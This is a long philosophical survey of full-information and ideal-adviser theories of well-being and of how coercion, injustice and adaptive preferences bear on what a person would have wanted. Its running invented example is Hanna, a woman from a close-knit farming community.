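Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk because it is familiar. Lonnie is dehydrated, which tourists often cannot detect by introspection, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, the better-informed version of Lonnie, knows this and also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids. He might still want himself to want them if he were in Lonnie's place. In that case, Railton says, Lonnie has an objective interest in clear liquids, even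 though he desires milk.

Railton explains that asking what A+ wants for himself would give the wrong answer, because A+ already has all the information and wants no more, whereas A may need more. Suppose Hanna would benefit from a bookkeeping course, which would teach her to check what happens to her wages. A fully informed Hanna would not want to take the course, since she already knows bookkeeping and what is in the accounts. An interpreter who copied the informed Hanna's desires would wrongly conclude that the course is no use to the actual Hanna.

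Philosophers call this mistake the conditional fallacy. Someone commits it when they ask how things would be under a condition and overlook that the condition would change the thing they are asking about. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, describes Railton's theory as designed to avoid it. On that theory, "Hanna-Plus" has no use for the course herself but can still want Hanna to take it.

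Using an adviser also changes what the interpreter may report. D(Hanna, informed) contains what an informed Hanna would want in her own life. If the interpreter has instead consulted the adviser, Hanna-Plus, he should say, "A fully informed Hanna would want her actual self to study." That can be true when "Hanna would have wanted to study" is false.

Appealing to a better-informed adviser also raises problems. Railton admits that A+ may be psychologically unable to set aside his present desires when he imagines being A. He compares this to a measurement that disturbs the thing measured, and recommends caution. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, adds that my adviser cannot want me to want what it would be irrational for me to want, so there must be some way for me to acquire the new desire rationally. If Hanna-Plus knows that the farm will go bankrupt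 in five years, but nobody could reliably convey this to Hanna, a sudden wish to train as an accountant might be irrational given what Hanna knows. On Shemmer's argument, Hanna-Plus could not then reasonably want Hanna to have that wish.

### Finding out now or growing up with the facts

Brandt and Railton both start with the person as they are and add information, rather than asking what the person would be like after growing up with it. Adding a single fact and supposing the person grew up knowing it can give different answers about what they would have wanted, as in this invented comparison.

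| When Hanna learns that there are no savings | Future wages | Past wages | Further schooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 30, last week | Wants to keep them | Wants them back | Does not want it |
| At 15, before her first wage | Wants to keep them | Has none to reclaim | Wants it, to provide for her old age |

If Hanna had learned at fifteen that nobody was saving for her, she would have had reason to think about how to earn a living, and she might have come to enjoy what she studied. By thirty, she has organised her life around the farm, and the same discovery would make her angry about the money without interesting her in books. Her sister should go by the late discovery when deciding what to do with next month's wages, because it leaves Hanna with the friendships, habits and tastes she has now. The early discovery is better for finding out whether Hanna's indifference to school grew out of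 the elders' story. Even if it did, hearing the truth now might not make her want to enrol.

Some desires come from experience that nobody can pass on in a conversation. In Railton's longer version of the story, Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse, then happens to buy a 7-Up because the sign looks familiar, and feels better. After several trips he comes to want clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad, perhaps without knowing why. If someone had told him on the first day that he was dehydrated, he might have drunk water out of duty and kept craving milk. Similarly, an interpreter who supposes that Hanna "knew about school" should say whether she had read about it or spent a term there.

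### Showing the same facts in different ways

Suppose the interpreter imagines telling Hanna the facts today. Velleman objects to Brandt that people can represent the same facts in different ways, which may affect their desires differently. Hanna could read that four in five students from farms finish their courses, or that one in five drop out. She could watch a film of a homesick student packing to go home, or one of the same student on graduation day. If her wishes depend on which film she sees, there is no single answer to what she would want if she knew the facts. Asking for the most vivid presentation does not help, since both films may be as vivid as possible.

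Sobel's account suggests a good reply, which is to aim for accuracy instead. The information should give Hanna a correct understanding of what an option would be like for her, including how it would feel. If she would be homesick for a fortnight and content for three years, a film about homesickness would mislead her even if every scene were true. This reply works better for the films than for the statistics, because "four in five finish" and "one in five drop out" are equally accurate, and Hanna can't learn from either whether she would finish.

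Vividness is also less simple than Brandt's procedure requires. Langkau (2021), in *Two kinds of imaginative vividness*, argues that no single notion of vividness can explain both what people learn by imagining and why some imaginings stir their emotions. A film that makes Hanna cry might teach her far less than a student's weekly timetable that doesn't move her at all. An interpreter can rely less on any one presentation by considering several fair ones and giving most weight to wishes that appear under all of them.

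### When the order of learning changes the answer

Railton's account requires a reasonably definite fact about what A+ would want. He points out that we often know how one small correction would affect a person, so we might reach A+ through a long series of small corrections. This works only if the order of the corrections doesn't affect the final result, which he admits is "a big 'if'".

A simple model that leaves shunning aside shows how order could matter. Suppose Hanna will want schooling if its attraction for her, which is 50, exceeds her loyalty to the elders, which starts at 60. There are two facts she does not know.

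- The savings do not exist. Learning this halves whatever loyalty she has at the time.
- The elders once paid for an operation that saved her life. Learning this adds 30 to her loyalty.

| Order of learning | Loyalty at first | After the first fact | After the second fact | Wants schooling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings, then operation | 60 | 30 | 60 | No |
| Operation, then savings | 60 | 90 | 45 | Yes |

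Both Hannas end up with the same information and no false beliefs, but only one wants to study. In general, if one fact multiplies her loyalty L by k and the other adds g, her final loyalty is kL + g or k(L + g), depending on which fact she learns first. The difference is (1 − k)g, or 15 here, whatever her initial loyalty. The order changes what she wants only because the attraction of schooling lies between the two final loyalties, 45 and 60. If the attraction were 80, she would want to study either way.

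Brandt's repetition widens the gap if every reminder works as the first one did. Her loyalty comes back to 60 every time if each round ends with the operation, but falls towards 30 if each round ends with the savings. Real reminders probably have less effect over time, but that doesn't guarantee that the two Hannas would end up equally loyal.

One reply is that a rational person considers both facts together, so the order in which they were learned should not matter. This is right for many practical choices. In the earlier calculation, enrolling was worth u − 100p to Hanna, and if she ends with the same u and p, it does not matter which she settled first. The reply is weaker for gratitude, resentment and taste, which people do not usually work out from a list of facts. Hanna-Plus could know that the order had affected her and try to correct for it, but she would still have to decide whether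 the right figure for her loyalty is 45, 60 or something else.

In laboratory experiments, Hu, Pessiglione and colleagues (2019) showed people several options one after another and found that they chose the best option more often when it came at the beginning. The experiments varied the order of options rather than of facts about someone's life, so they support the model only indirectly. Someone who suspects such an effect in Hanna's case can ask what she would want given each order of the facts. If the answers differ, he should not report only one.

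### Whether one mind could compare many lives

Two facts may be enough to decide about a course, but a theory of Hanna's whole good has to rank all the lives open to her. Rosati (1995) calls theories like Brandt's and Railton's "Ideal Advisor" accounts, and notes that they seem to solve the problem of comparing very different lives. An adviser who knew what each life was like could say which she preferred.

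Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubts that anyone could have this knowledge. Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out the argument as a series of alternatives. In the report model, the adviser learns about the lives from descriptions instead of living them. But an experience may contain information that people can get only by having that experience. A lifelong sceptic may not learn from a description what worship is like for Hanna.

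The adviser could live the lives one after another, but then the earlier ones would affect how she experiences the later ones. In Sobel's example, a person who has had many kisses can no longer experience one as someone who had never kissed anyone would. In the amnesia model, the adviser forgets each life before starting the next, so she can experience a first kiss in each life as her first. But her judgements from different lives may still conflict. She may rank the farm first after living as a devout farmer and the university first after living as a scholar, and the model would still need a way to combine these rankings.

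Rosati thinks there is a more basic difficulty than memory. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, contrasts choosing between licorice and peach ice cream with choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness. Eating licorice ice cream doesn't require a new personality, but fully appreciating either of these lives requires already being a certain sort of person. On this view, an adviser who could appreciate both would have to change character so readily that she would have none of her own from which to prefer one. Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that attempts to imagine such an adviser lead to vexing problems, not that one is impossible.

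Loeb (1995) agrees with much of Sobel's case but, in Gwern's summary, puts more weight on practical limits. Learning enough about the alternatives would take lifetimes, and the adviser's verdict might change with each new piece of information. Limiting the adviser to the science of the person's own time would make the task smaller, but it would also make a person's good depend, implausibly, on when they lived.

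Most defenders respond by requiring less of the adviser. Norlin suggests that the adviser should know everything the person is capable of knowing, instead of everything there is to know, and Murphy allows that a more modest requirement might escape Sobel's and Rosati's objections. Gwern would drop the assumption that the adviser never makes a mistake. Stephen Campbell, whose thesis Gwern describes, has the adviser compare lives in pairs and accepts a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. A commenter on Gwern's post adds that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and some another, the lives may be incomparable.

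These replies seem adequate for most of what an interpreter does. He may need to know only whether Hanna would like one course at one college, and former members of the community can tell him a good deal about that. But Rosati's problem arises even with only two lives if schooling would turn Hanna from someone who values obedience into someone who values making up her own mind.

Rosati also asks why a person should care what her adviser wants. An adviser needs empathy to understand how a person's bluntness hurts her friends. If that person lacks empathy, the adviser's wishes may mean as little to her as a chocolate lover's advice means to someone who hates chocolate. In Rosati's view, a full-information account identifies a person with her current motives, although her ideals may conflict with them. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's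 ideals are part of what motivates her. An adviser who recommends school is then appealing to a motive Hanna already has if she wishes she were more curious, but if she has no such wish, Beaulieu's reply gives her no reason to listen.

### When more information does not help

Hanna may fully understand an option and still be unable to see it as meant for her. The philosopher Susan Babbitt raises this problem for the view that an autonomous choice is one made with full information, good reasoning and a vivid awareness of the consequences. She sees some merit in the view because it respects the person choosing without implying that every choice is good. But oppression can give people preferences that deny or play down their own interest in flourishing. Babbitt doubts that better information will change these preferences if the person lacks a sense of self that could support a fuller life.

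Suppose Hanna has learned from childhood that she matters only as a help to others. She reads that people who left the farm to study mostly enjoy their work. She believes it and can picture their lives in detail, but she feels about them as she might about the lives of astronauts. She has no mistaken beliefs about colleges left for the interpreter to correct.

A defender of full information can answer that such a self-image usually depends on other false beliefs, for example that girls cannot learn mathematics. If so, correcting those beliefs may change what Hanna wants. But perhaps she knows she would do well and still thinks that her own enjoyment does not count. The interpreter can then accept her indifference as what she would want even with full information, or he can say that her sense of self is damaged. To call it damaged, he needs a standard for a healthy sense of self, which a list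 of facts about schools and wages does not provide.

Railton accepts that cultures can teach people to want things contrary to their interests. He also thinks that some people may by nature need unappealing things to flourish, and he warns against wishful thinking about this. An interpreter should take the warning seriously whether they find Hanna's indifference sad or convenient.

### Why not use the desires she has?

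David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) asks why, if Hanna's desires determine what is good for her, anyone should replace them with desires she would have under better conditions.

Enoch compares this with reading a watch. It makes sense to check the battery first, because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the reading *made* it three o'clock, every reading would be correct and there would be no such reason to check the battery. Similarly, it makes sense to correct Hanna's beliefs if her desires are a way of detecting what is good for her anyway. But many full-information theorists hold that suitable desires make things good for a person. In Enoch's view, they have no such reason to correct anything, and their theories look rigged to give acceptable answers.

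Enoch also rejects other justifications, which Sobel summarises. One is that informed desires are a better match than actual desires for our judgements about what benefits people. Enoch answers that many possible theories would fit those judgements, so a theory needs something else in its favour. Lewis suggested another, that we ordinarily trust our desires more when we can fully imagine what we want. Enoch replies that this shows only that we treat informed desires as better evidence of what is valuable. He concedes that his objection does not work against philosophers who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value. Sobel points out that many defenders of informed-desire accounts do propose this.

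Sobel's own answer is that a desire formed in ignorance is, in a sense, not for the option as it really is. If Hanna dislikes school because she pictures teachers beating the pupils, she dislikes a place that does not exist. Correcting the picture shows whether she dislikes the real one. Sobel compares this with testing which ice cream someone likes best. The testers may cleanse the taster's palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time and vary the order. These steps help her taste each flavour properly, and the testers don't need a view about which one should win.

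Enoch might say that a person's actual desires at least belong to her, whereas a good based on an idealized self could be alien to her. Sobel replies that people do not usually feel alienated from what they would want if they knew more. Visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and it would be odd for a visitor to refuse to ask because the resulting wish for a particular restaurant was not yet her own. People can also feel alienated from their actual desires.

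The ice-cream example makes Sobel's case look easier than it is. The taster presumably always wanted a flavour she would enjoy, so the test may only tell her how to get one. Sobel discusses this objection along with Donald Hubin's proposal to rely on what people actually desire for its own sake and use information only to find the means to it. Hubin's proposal is enough to handle the case of Hanna's wages if she hands them over only to be secure in old age, since the payments do nothing for that aim. Schooling is a harder case because she may value obedience for its own sake. If she would stop valuing it after learning more about the elders, Hubin's approach keeps the desire, while Sobel's may drop it. An interpreter should therefore correct mistakes about means first, since almost nobody would object to that, and require a stronger defence for any further change.

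Sobel did not persuade Enoch, who answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Another defence compares value with colour. On the standard account, Norlin explains, a thing is yellow if it would look yellow to a certain kind of person under certain conditions. One can specify good light on that account without supposing that colours exist independently of how things look. But people who largely agree about what good light is disagree about its equivalent for desires. Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* lists several candidates, including full information, vivid acquaintance with the facts, and the result of a long process of reflection or of bargaining between different perspectives. Even if Enoch is wrong and some idealization is legitimate, an interpreter still has to choose one.

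### Choosing the facts and judging the reaction

Brandt tries to keep values out of the choice of facts by counting information as relevant if being aware of it would affect the desire. This lets in too much, such as photographs of a crash on the college bus route, which might put Hanna off studying although the risk is tiny. Most interpreters would leave the photographs out because they would affect her far more than the danger warrants, but that is already a judgement about how much a small risk should matter to her. Sobel's test is narrower, since it admits only what helps her understand what school would be like. But school would involve new friends as well as missed Sunday services, and an interpreter with an hour to talk to her must decide how much of it to give to each.

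The interpreter must also decide how vividly to present the facts. If he thinks family ties matter most, he may describe her mother's empty kitchen in detail and merely list the pleasures of study, without telling her anything false. To be neutral by presenting gains and losses with equal force, he would still have to say what makes descriptions of a kitchen and a lecture equally forceful.

He must also decide which of her reactions count. Suppose Hanna learns the truth about the savings and for a month wants nothing to do with anyone. The interpreter will probably call this shock and wait for it to pass. If she decided on the spot to keep her wages, he would probably accept the decision at once. Piper, in the chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, argues that Brandt's procedure distinguishes psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, rather than rational from irrational ones. Martha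 Nussbaum likewise objects that informed-desire views depend on unacknowledged values. The interpreter may be right that Hanna's month of withdrawal is little evidence of what she wants, but he would be more credible if he had decided, before telling her anything, how long to wait and which reactions to discount.

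## Assuming no coercion or injustice

Correcting Hanna's false beliefs would not remove the threat she lives under. Even if she knew exactly where her wages go, she would still know that her family will stop speaking to her if she leaves to study, and this knowledge may be what keeps her at home. An interpreter who suspects this will want a reference history without coercion. To construct one, he has to decide which parts of her life were coercive, and philosophers disagree about how to tell.

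### Threats and offers

Kiener's *Coercion* separates physical coercion, such as locking someone up, from volitional coercion, which usually works through threats. A robber who says "your money or your life" leaves the victim a choice but makes only one option bearable. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they do.

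Whether someone is worse off depends on what one compares their position with. The philosopher Robert Nozick called this point of comparison the *baseline* in his 1969 article "Coercion", which started most of the modern debate. A statistical baseline is what would normally happen, and a moral baseline is what ought to happen. A robber's victim is worse off by either baseline, because people normally keep their money and ought to be able to.

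In Nozick's slave example, the statistical and moral baselines classify the same proposal differently. A slave owner beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave does. One day he proposes to skip the next beating if, and only if, the slave performs a certain task. Suppose a beating lowers the slave's well-being by 10 units and the task lowers it by 3. Normally the slave would be at −10 tomorrow, and the proposal lets him reach −3, so by the statistical baseline it is an offer that leaves him 7 units better off. But nobody ought to beat him at all, so the moral baseline is 0 or higher. The best he can now get is −3, so by that baseline the proposal is a threat.

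Nozick uses whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the morally required course of events, so he faces a threat. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, retells another of Nozick's cases, in which a dealer usually sells an addict a dose for $20 and one day demands that the addict also perform a disagreeable task. We may suppose that the dealer morally ought to supply nothing. The addict prefers the usual arrangement, so the statistical baseline applies and the dealer's demand is also a threat.

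Hanna's interpreter wants to remove the coercion to find out what she wants, but under Nozick's rule he may have to know what she wants before he can say what was coercive.

### Is shunning a threat?

Suppose an elder tells Hanna that her family will stop speaking to her if she enrols. Whether he has threatened her depends on the baseline we compare that outcome with.

| Baseline | If Hanna leaves to study | The elder's statement |
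|---|---|---|
| What is usual in her community | Her family stops speaking to her | A warning |
| What is usual in the surrounding country | Her family stays in touch | A threat |
| What is right, if adults may choose their company | Her family may do either | A warning |
| What is right, if families owe each other contact | Her family stays in touch | A threat |

The first two rows differ only in the reference class, so the statistical baseline again requires deciding which group is hers. The last two differ over a moral question. Most people think an adult may drop a friend for almost any reason, but far fewer would say parents may cut off a daughter to punish her for studying. Her age also matters, because her parents owed her much more at twelve than they do at thirty, so the same words could have been a threat then and only a warning now.

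The elder might also promise that the family will keep talking to her if she sends home half of whatever she earns after college. Like the slave owner's proposal, this is an offer when judged by local custom, but a threat if her family owes her contact whether or not she sends money.

Many earlier writers would not have called shunning coercion, because they tied the word to force and violence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, John Stuart Mill took a wider view. He wrote of "the moral coercion of public opinion" and thought that people might as well be in prison as shut out from earning a living. He also thought that social intolerance leads people to disguise their opinions rather than give them up. If this is true of Hanna, she already wants to study and keeps quiet about it, so the interpreter does not need to imagine a different past. But Mill was writing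 about adults with unpopular views, and a threat that has surrounded someone since she was three may shape what she wants as well as silence her.

### With and without a moral test

On moralised accounts of coercion, a proposal is coercive only if it is morally illegitimate. "Sleep with me or I will fire you" is coercive on such a view, but "do your job or I will fire you" is not. Alan Wertheimer's "two-pronged theory" of 1987 adds that the victim must be morally entitled to give in. In Kiener's examples, a person may be entitled to damage a car to save their arm, but not to kill someone to save their flowers.

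Hanna is surely entitled to give up college to keep her family, so on Wertheimer's theory, whether she is coerced depends on whether the shunning wrongs her. But suppose the elders also demand that she shun her own sister, who left last year, and that she ought to refuse. Then on his theory she is not coerced into it, however frightened she is. That may be the right answer when we are deciding whether to blame her, but it is a poor guide to what she wants, because her fear hides her feelings about her sister just as much whether or not she was entitled to give in to it. Some theorists already hold that coercion means different things when we excuse a wrong and when we cancel someone's consent. Finding out what a person would have wanted seems to be a third purpose, one that doesn't require Wertheimer's second condition.

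Zimmerman objects to any moral test for coercion. He asks whether employers coerce workers who must take a bad job or starve. If coercion requires a prior wrong, he argues, people have to settle whether the economic system is just before they can say whether it is coercive, and by then nobody will care whether it is coercive. He also thinks coercion is wrong because it undermines freedom, which a moral test misses.

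Zimmerman's alternative keeps a morally neutral baseline, so the slave does receive an offer. The offer is coercive because the slave would strongly prefer to start out free, this starting point is feasible, and the owner actively prevents him from reaching it. Zimmerman illustrates the last condition with two factory owners on an island. One kidnaps a man, leaves him on the beach and then offers him a terrible job. The other finds the man there and offers him an equally terrible job. Both exploit the man, but only the kidnapper coerces him.

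For Hanna, the preferred starting point might be one in which she can study and still talk to her mother. This is feasible, since families elsewhere manage it. The elders prevent it if they order her relatives to break off contact, but it is much less clear that anyone prevents it if each relative simply loses interest in people who leave. An interpreter can investigate this without first deciding what families owe each other.

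Even so, moral judgements may still play a part. An editor asked Zimmerman about a thief who has used a stolen car for years. The owner takes it back and offers to return it if the thief does a disagreeable task. If a thief had taken the car from its rightful owner and made the same offer, it would clearly be coercive, and the only salient difference is who had a right to the car. Zimmerman admits that he is not sure what to say about the case.

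A more serious limitation for the interpreter is that Zimmerman's test depends on what the person strongly prefers. If Hanna is keen to study but afraid to, she counts as coerced. If she would stay on the farm even with no threat of shunning, she does not prefer the other starting point, so by this test nobody has coerced her into staying. That seems right about her choice, but it leaves open whether years of threats are why she has no interest in studying.

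### When nobody makes a threat

Much of what shapes a person's desires involves no proposal from anyone. Suppose Hanna's family never mentions shunning. School doesn't come up, the women she admires all left it at fourteen, and by thirty she finds the idea of going back faintly ridiculous. According to Kiener, almost all theorists assume that only a person or group can coerce, so an interpreter who removes only coercion may leave this childhood unchanged. Steven Lukes, among others, counts the shaping of people's desires as a form of power, and an interpreter who agrees will want to remove more than threats.

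Raymond Geuss offers a way to do so without identifying who is to blame. His perfect-knowledge approach works much like the full-information accounts, but in his *optimal-conditions* approach, a person's real interests are those they would form in conditions of freedom. *On Needs and Interests* (2006), a set of notes on Geuss's book, lists non-deprivation, non-coercion and "minimally correct information" among these conditions.

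If Hanna had perfect knowledge, she would still be on the farm, with no money of her own and surrounded by her relatives' opinions. Under optimal conditions she might know less, but she would have savings and could come and go without penalty. Gilabert suggests in *Real Interests, Well-Being, and Ideology Critique* that the two approaches may lead to the same result, because perhaps only free people can acquire perfect knowledge. Hanna can hardly find out whether she would enjoy a term at college when attending one would mean losing her family.

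Gilabert also describes the worry that optimal conditions are too utopian to matter to people in their current circumstances. Geuss can answer that the comparison shows what is wrong with those circumstances and in which direction to change them. Gilabert's own objection is that "interest" has two senses, and that what a person would want in good conditions need not be what is good for them. This matters to a critic of society, but an interpreter who asks only what Hanna would have wanted can accept the objection and still use the approach.

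But someone has to decide which conditions are optimal. The elders might say that a person forms sound wishes in a quiet place with enough to eat, steady work and daily prayer, and that Hanna has had all of these. A schoolteacher might say that nobody can form sound wishes without meeting people who disagree. If we leave the decision to Hanna, she will judge by standards she acquired under the conditions in dispute. We could instead consult the Hanna who grew up in optimal conditions, but someone would first have to choose those conditions.

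The interpreter can start by removing from the history whatever both sides would call a bad basis for a wish, such as hunger, beatings or lies. The elders could hardly defend the story about the savings as a good basis, so he may remove it. They do defend shunning, so this method doesn't tell him whether to remove that too.

### Sour grapes and hidden causes

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) looks for the fault in how a desire forms instead of in the surrounding conditions. His model of an adaptive preference is the fox in the fable, who can't reach some grapes, decides they are sour and stops wanting them. Colburn (2011) explains in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* that Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which someone knowingly trains themselves to want what they can have. Elster thinks that adaptive preferences undermine a person's autonomy but character planning doesn't.

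Colburn agrees but finds the reasons inadequate. Elster treats autonomy as whatever remains after removing desires formed by faulty mechanisms, and so cannot also use it to explain what makes a mechanism faulty. He also draws the contrast with character planning in three different ways, and Colburn argues that none of them works:

- *Sour grapes are purely causal.* But in any sense in which this is true, character planning has causes too.
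- *Sour grapes are unconscious.* But so is the way most people come to want food or sleep.
- *Drives produce sour grapes, whereas character planning follows a person's wishes about what to want.* But those wishes can themselves be suspect. Marilyn Friedman describes a wife whose upbringing has taught her to want to be obedient, and who therefore suppresses her own wish not to wash the dishes.

Colburn proposes that autonomy means deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. It is undermined by *covert influences*, which can explain a person's desire only if they stay hidden from that person. In an example Colburn takes from Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single-frame pictures of ice cream during a film, and people leave their seats wanting some. If they learned about the pictures, they might find other reasons for wanting ice cream, or come to see the desire as an alien craving,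 but the pictures alone would no longer explain a sincere preference. The influence on the fox is also covert, because he could not go on believing that the grapes were sour if he knew that his only reason was that he couldn't reach them. Character planning is not covert, because the person is aware of it.

Imagine Hanna loved her cousin's schoolbooks until she was fourteen, when she realised she would never be allowed to stay in school. Within a month she was saying that books make people proud, and she still says so. If she believes this only because school was out of reach, the influence is covert. Now imagine that at fourteen she cried for a week and then deliberately set about learning to love the farm, since she was going to spend her life there. She would have no covert influence to discover, although the elders put the same pressure on her in both cases.

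Colburn's test therefore has the advantage that an interpreter can apply it without deciding whether the elders did anything wrong. For the same reason, he can't use it to decide what to leave out of an uncoerced history. Elders who announced openly that they were raising girls to prefer the farm might pass the test. Bruckner (2011) goes further, arguing in *Colburn on Covert Influences* that Colburn has not established that anything is wrong with covertly formed preferences. Colburn (2015) kept and extended his idea in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, proposing that our preferences are authentic if and only if they have no covert explanations.

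### Enoch on injustice

In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) considers a woman in a highly conservative society who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She prefers this arrangement and feels no inner conflict about it. Enoch thinks the preference is still not fully hers.

He separates two things people value under the name of autonomy. *Sovereignty* is having the last word, and the woman has it if nobody stops her from giving her food away. *Nonalienation* is living by one's own deep commitments, and he thinks she lacks this. He reaches this explanation after rejecting several others.

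One account is that a desire lacks autonomy when it conflicts with a person's wishes about what to desire. The woman has no such conflict, and Enoch takes her inner harmony as a sign of how deep the oppression goes. Another account is that her preference lacks autonomy because its content is bad. But someone might autonomously choose the same sacrifice out of love, in a place where nobody expected it of women. Also, if we used unjust means to give her better preferences, those would not be fully hers either. A third approach is to examine the history of a desire in morally neutral terms. We might check for coercion and manipulation, or ask whether the person would accept how the desire arose, as John Christman once proposed. Enoch answers that deeply oppressed people might accept it, and that they may never have been coerced or manipulated in any clear sense. He also doubts that anyone can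 define coercion or manipulation without moral terms.

His own criterion is historical and moral. A preference is nonautonomous if unjust conditions, which violated the person's rights or entitlements, shaped it in the appropriate way. The fox's preference counts as autonomous because nobody wronged him. If the fox had been entitled to grapes within his reach, and Aesop had taken them away, the same change in preference would have been nonautonomous.

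Several qualifications belong to the account:

- The injustice must be towards the person whose preference it is.
- Its being an injustice must matter to how the preference formed. If kidnappers hold someone for years in a room with a piano, and he comes to love playing, his love of the piano may be fully his own. Enoch admits that he has no exact rule for telling such cases apart.
- Autonomy comes in degrees. A preference has less of it the more serious the injustice was, and the larger its part in producing the preference.
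- The injustice cannot consist in this same loss of autonomy, or the account would be circular. An earlier violation of autonomy can count.
- Other things, such as false beliefs or inner conflict, can also reduce autonomy.
- A person can later make such a preference her own, perhaps by understanding how it arose and endorsing it anyway.

He also applies the criterion only to certain comparisons. A teenager who chooses philosophy over law because she knows she will never be a great composer hasn't adapted her preferences if she always ranked philosophy above law. She has adapted them if she now ranks philosophy above composing, and would even if she could become a great composer. Refusing school may likewise be Hanna's best available option, in which case her ranking can be entirely her own, however unfair her options are.

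But suppose she no longer wants school under any conditions. If the elders wronged her by threatening her, and the threat made her indifferent, her indifference is nonautonomous. She also discovered a fondness for cows because the elders kept her home from school to milk them, and that fondness looks more like the piano example.

Enoch concludes that the usual reason for respecting a choice, that it is the person's own, is weaker and may even disappear when the preference behind the choice is nonautonomous. This is not in itself a reason to interfere, and there may be other good reasons not to. For one thing, it is often hard to tell whether someone's preference came from injustice or from making the best of bad options.

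### Relying on a theory of justice

The criterion depends on a view about what is unjust, and Enoch accepts that fully explaining why a preference lacks autonomy would require a full theory of injustice. He thinks we can usually rely on clear cases instead, and he finds it unsurprising that justice matters to whether a decision is someone's own. If a demanding theory of justice implies that many of our preferences are not fully autonomous, he considers that sad but not implausible, and blames politics rather than his account.

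This candour is useful to an interpreter, who can write "assuming that shunning wrongs Hanna" at the top of his report and let the reader disagree. But clear cases of injustice, such as slavery or keeping a woman's wages by lying about where they go, will not always help him. Shunning is not a clear case, because a thoughtful person could defend a family's right to withdraw. Enoch notes the same difficulty about Mormon polygamy, where liberals and members of the community disagree deeply about whether the upbringing of girls is unjust. An elder and a schoolteacher could both apply Enoch's criterion carefully and still construct different uncoerced histories for Hanna.

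Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, offers two counterexamples. In the first, a gay man in a severely homophobic society values doing everything himself. He can't end the attacks and police intimidation alone, so he reluctantly joins a group of activists. Over time he comes to value working together so much that he would choose it even if he could succeed alone. Oppression produced this preference by leaving him no way to succeed alone, yet Pettigrew hesitates to call it nonautonomous.

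In the other example, a society believes that men have innate moral wisdom, so it never criticises or restrains boys. It gives girls plenty of freedom but corrects them when they are selfish or cruel. The men grow up with bad values and the women with sound ones. The society treats women unjustly by regarding them as morally inferior, and this treatment shapes their values, but Pettigrew is reluctant to say that the women's preferences lack any autonomy.

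Enoch could reply that the activist may have made his preference his own, since the activist knows very well how he came by it. He could also reply that the girls' upbringing may resemble the piano case, if the correction shaped their values and the contempt behind it did not. These replies are reasonable, but they depend heavily on the phrase "in the appropriate way", the part of the account that Enoch leaves to intuition. An interpreter could use the same phrase to excuse any influence whose results he likes.

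Pettigrew also suspects that Enoch's account is circular. A society might offer women caring roles and men self-interested ones, and raise each to want, in moderation, what it will give them. Everyone would get what they want, and nobody would want anything irrational. Whether this society is oppressive seems to depend partly on whether those preferences are adaptive in the bad way, but on Enoch's account that depends on whether the society is oppressive. Pettigrew thinks there may then be no fact of the matter, rather than one we might fail to discover.

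The circle does not affect wrongs that we can identify without knowing whose preferences are satisfied. For example, the elders cheated Hanna of her wages whether or not she was content to hand them over. The circle is a much greater problem for the gentle version of her childhood, in which nobody threatened or lied, and everyone raised her to want the life she got.

### What would have taken its place

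Even if the interpreter correctly concludes that injustice produced Hanna's indifference, they can't infer from this what she would have wanted instead. Under Enoch's criterion, we evaluate a desire by its actual causes, but D(Hanna, uncoerced) describes the desires she would have had if she had grown up without those causes.

Hanna might have wanted to study, to run the dairy, or to marry at twenty and never think about school. In the invented survey used earlier, only 30% of people from her community's mild families wanted further schooling, so if she had been raised with hardly any talk of shunning, she would probably have declined too. An interpreter therefore can't conclude that she would have accepted without the threat just because the threat made her refuse.

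Whether a preference is autonomous can depend on what the person would have wanted without the injustice. Enoch thinks that a preference caused by injustice may still be autonomous if another cause was also present and would have been enough alone. To know whether Hanna's faith would have been enough to keep her out of school, the interpreter has to work out what she would have wanted without the threat. He therefore can't use Enoch's verdict on her preference to find that out.

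There may also be no particular thing the person would have wanted without the coercion or injustice. Enoch suggests in a footnote that an oppressive society may leave the hungry woman no possible life that is really hers, rather than keep her from one that is. Raskoff (2024), in *Abortion Restrictions and Formative Autonomy*, reaches a related conclusion without relying on oppression. Her example is a 2021 Texas law that prohibited most abortions after about six weeks of pregnancy. Some women who still had a legal choice had to make it at the appointment where they learned they were pregnant. Nobody coerced them into either option, but many had no time to make up their minds.

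Raskoff argues that, at least sometimes, people create their preferences when making a hard choice rather than discover what they already wanted, and partly choose what kind of person to be. If schooling is such a choice for Hanna, removing the threat gives her a chance to form a preference she doesn't yet have. The interpreter can try to predict what preference she would have formed, but he should not describe it as the wish that the elders suppressed.

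### No upbringing without pressure

An interpreter who removed every pressure from a person's history in order to remove injustice would also remove her ordinary upbringing. Parents make children go to bed, say thank you and visit their grandmother, often by threatening to take something away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes coercion as seemingly indispensable in raising children. Parents also choose a child's first language, food and neighbours long before she can agree to them. Without all of this, Hanna would have no language in which to form a wish for an education, and nobody to miss if she left.

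The problem remains if we look at the person who applies the pressure. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* uses the term "coercee-focused" for accounts that explain coercion by what changes for the person who receives the threat, and most accounts that need a baseline are of this kind. Anderson, as Kiener summarises his view, looks instead at whether someone uses a significant difference in power to limit what another person can do. The elders do this to Hanna, but a parent who lifts a toddler away from the stove does it too, so this test doesn't distinguish the two cases.

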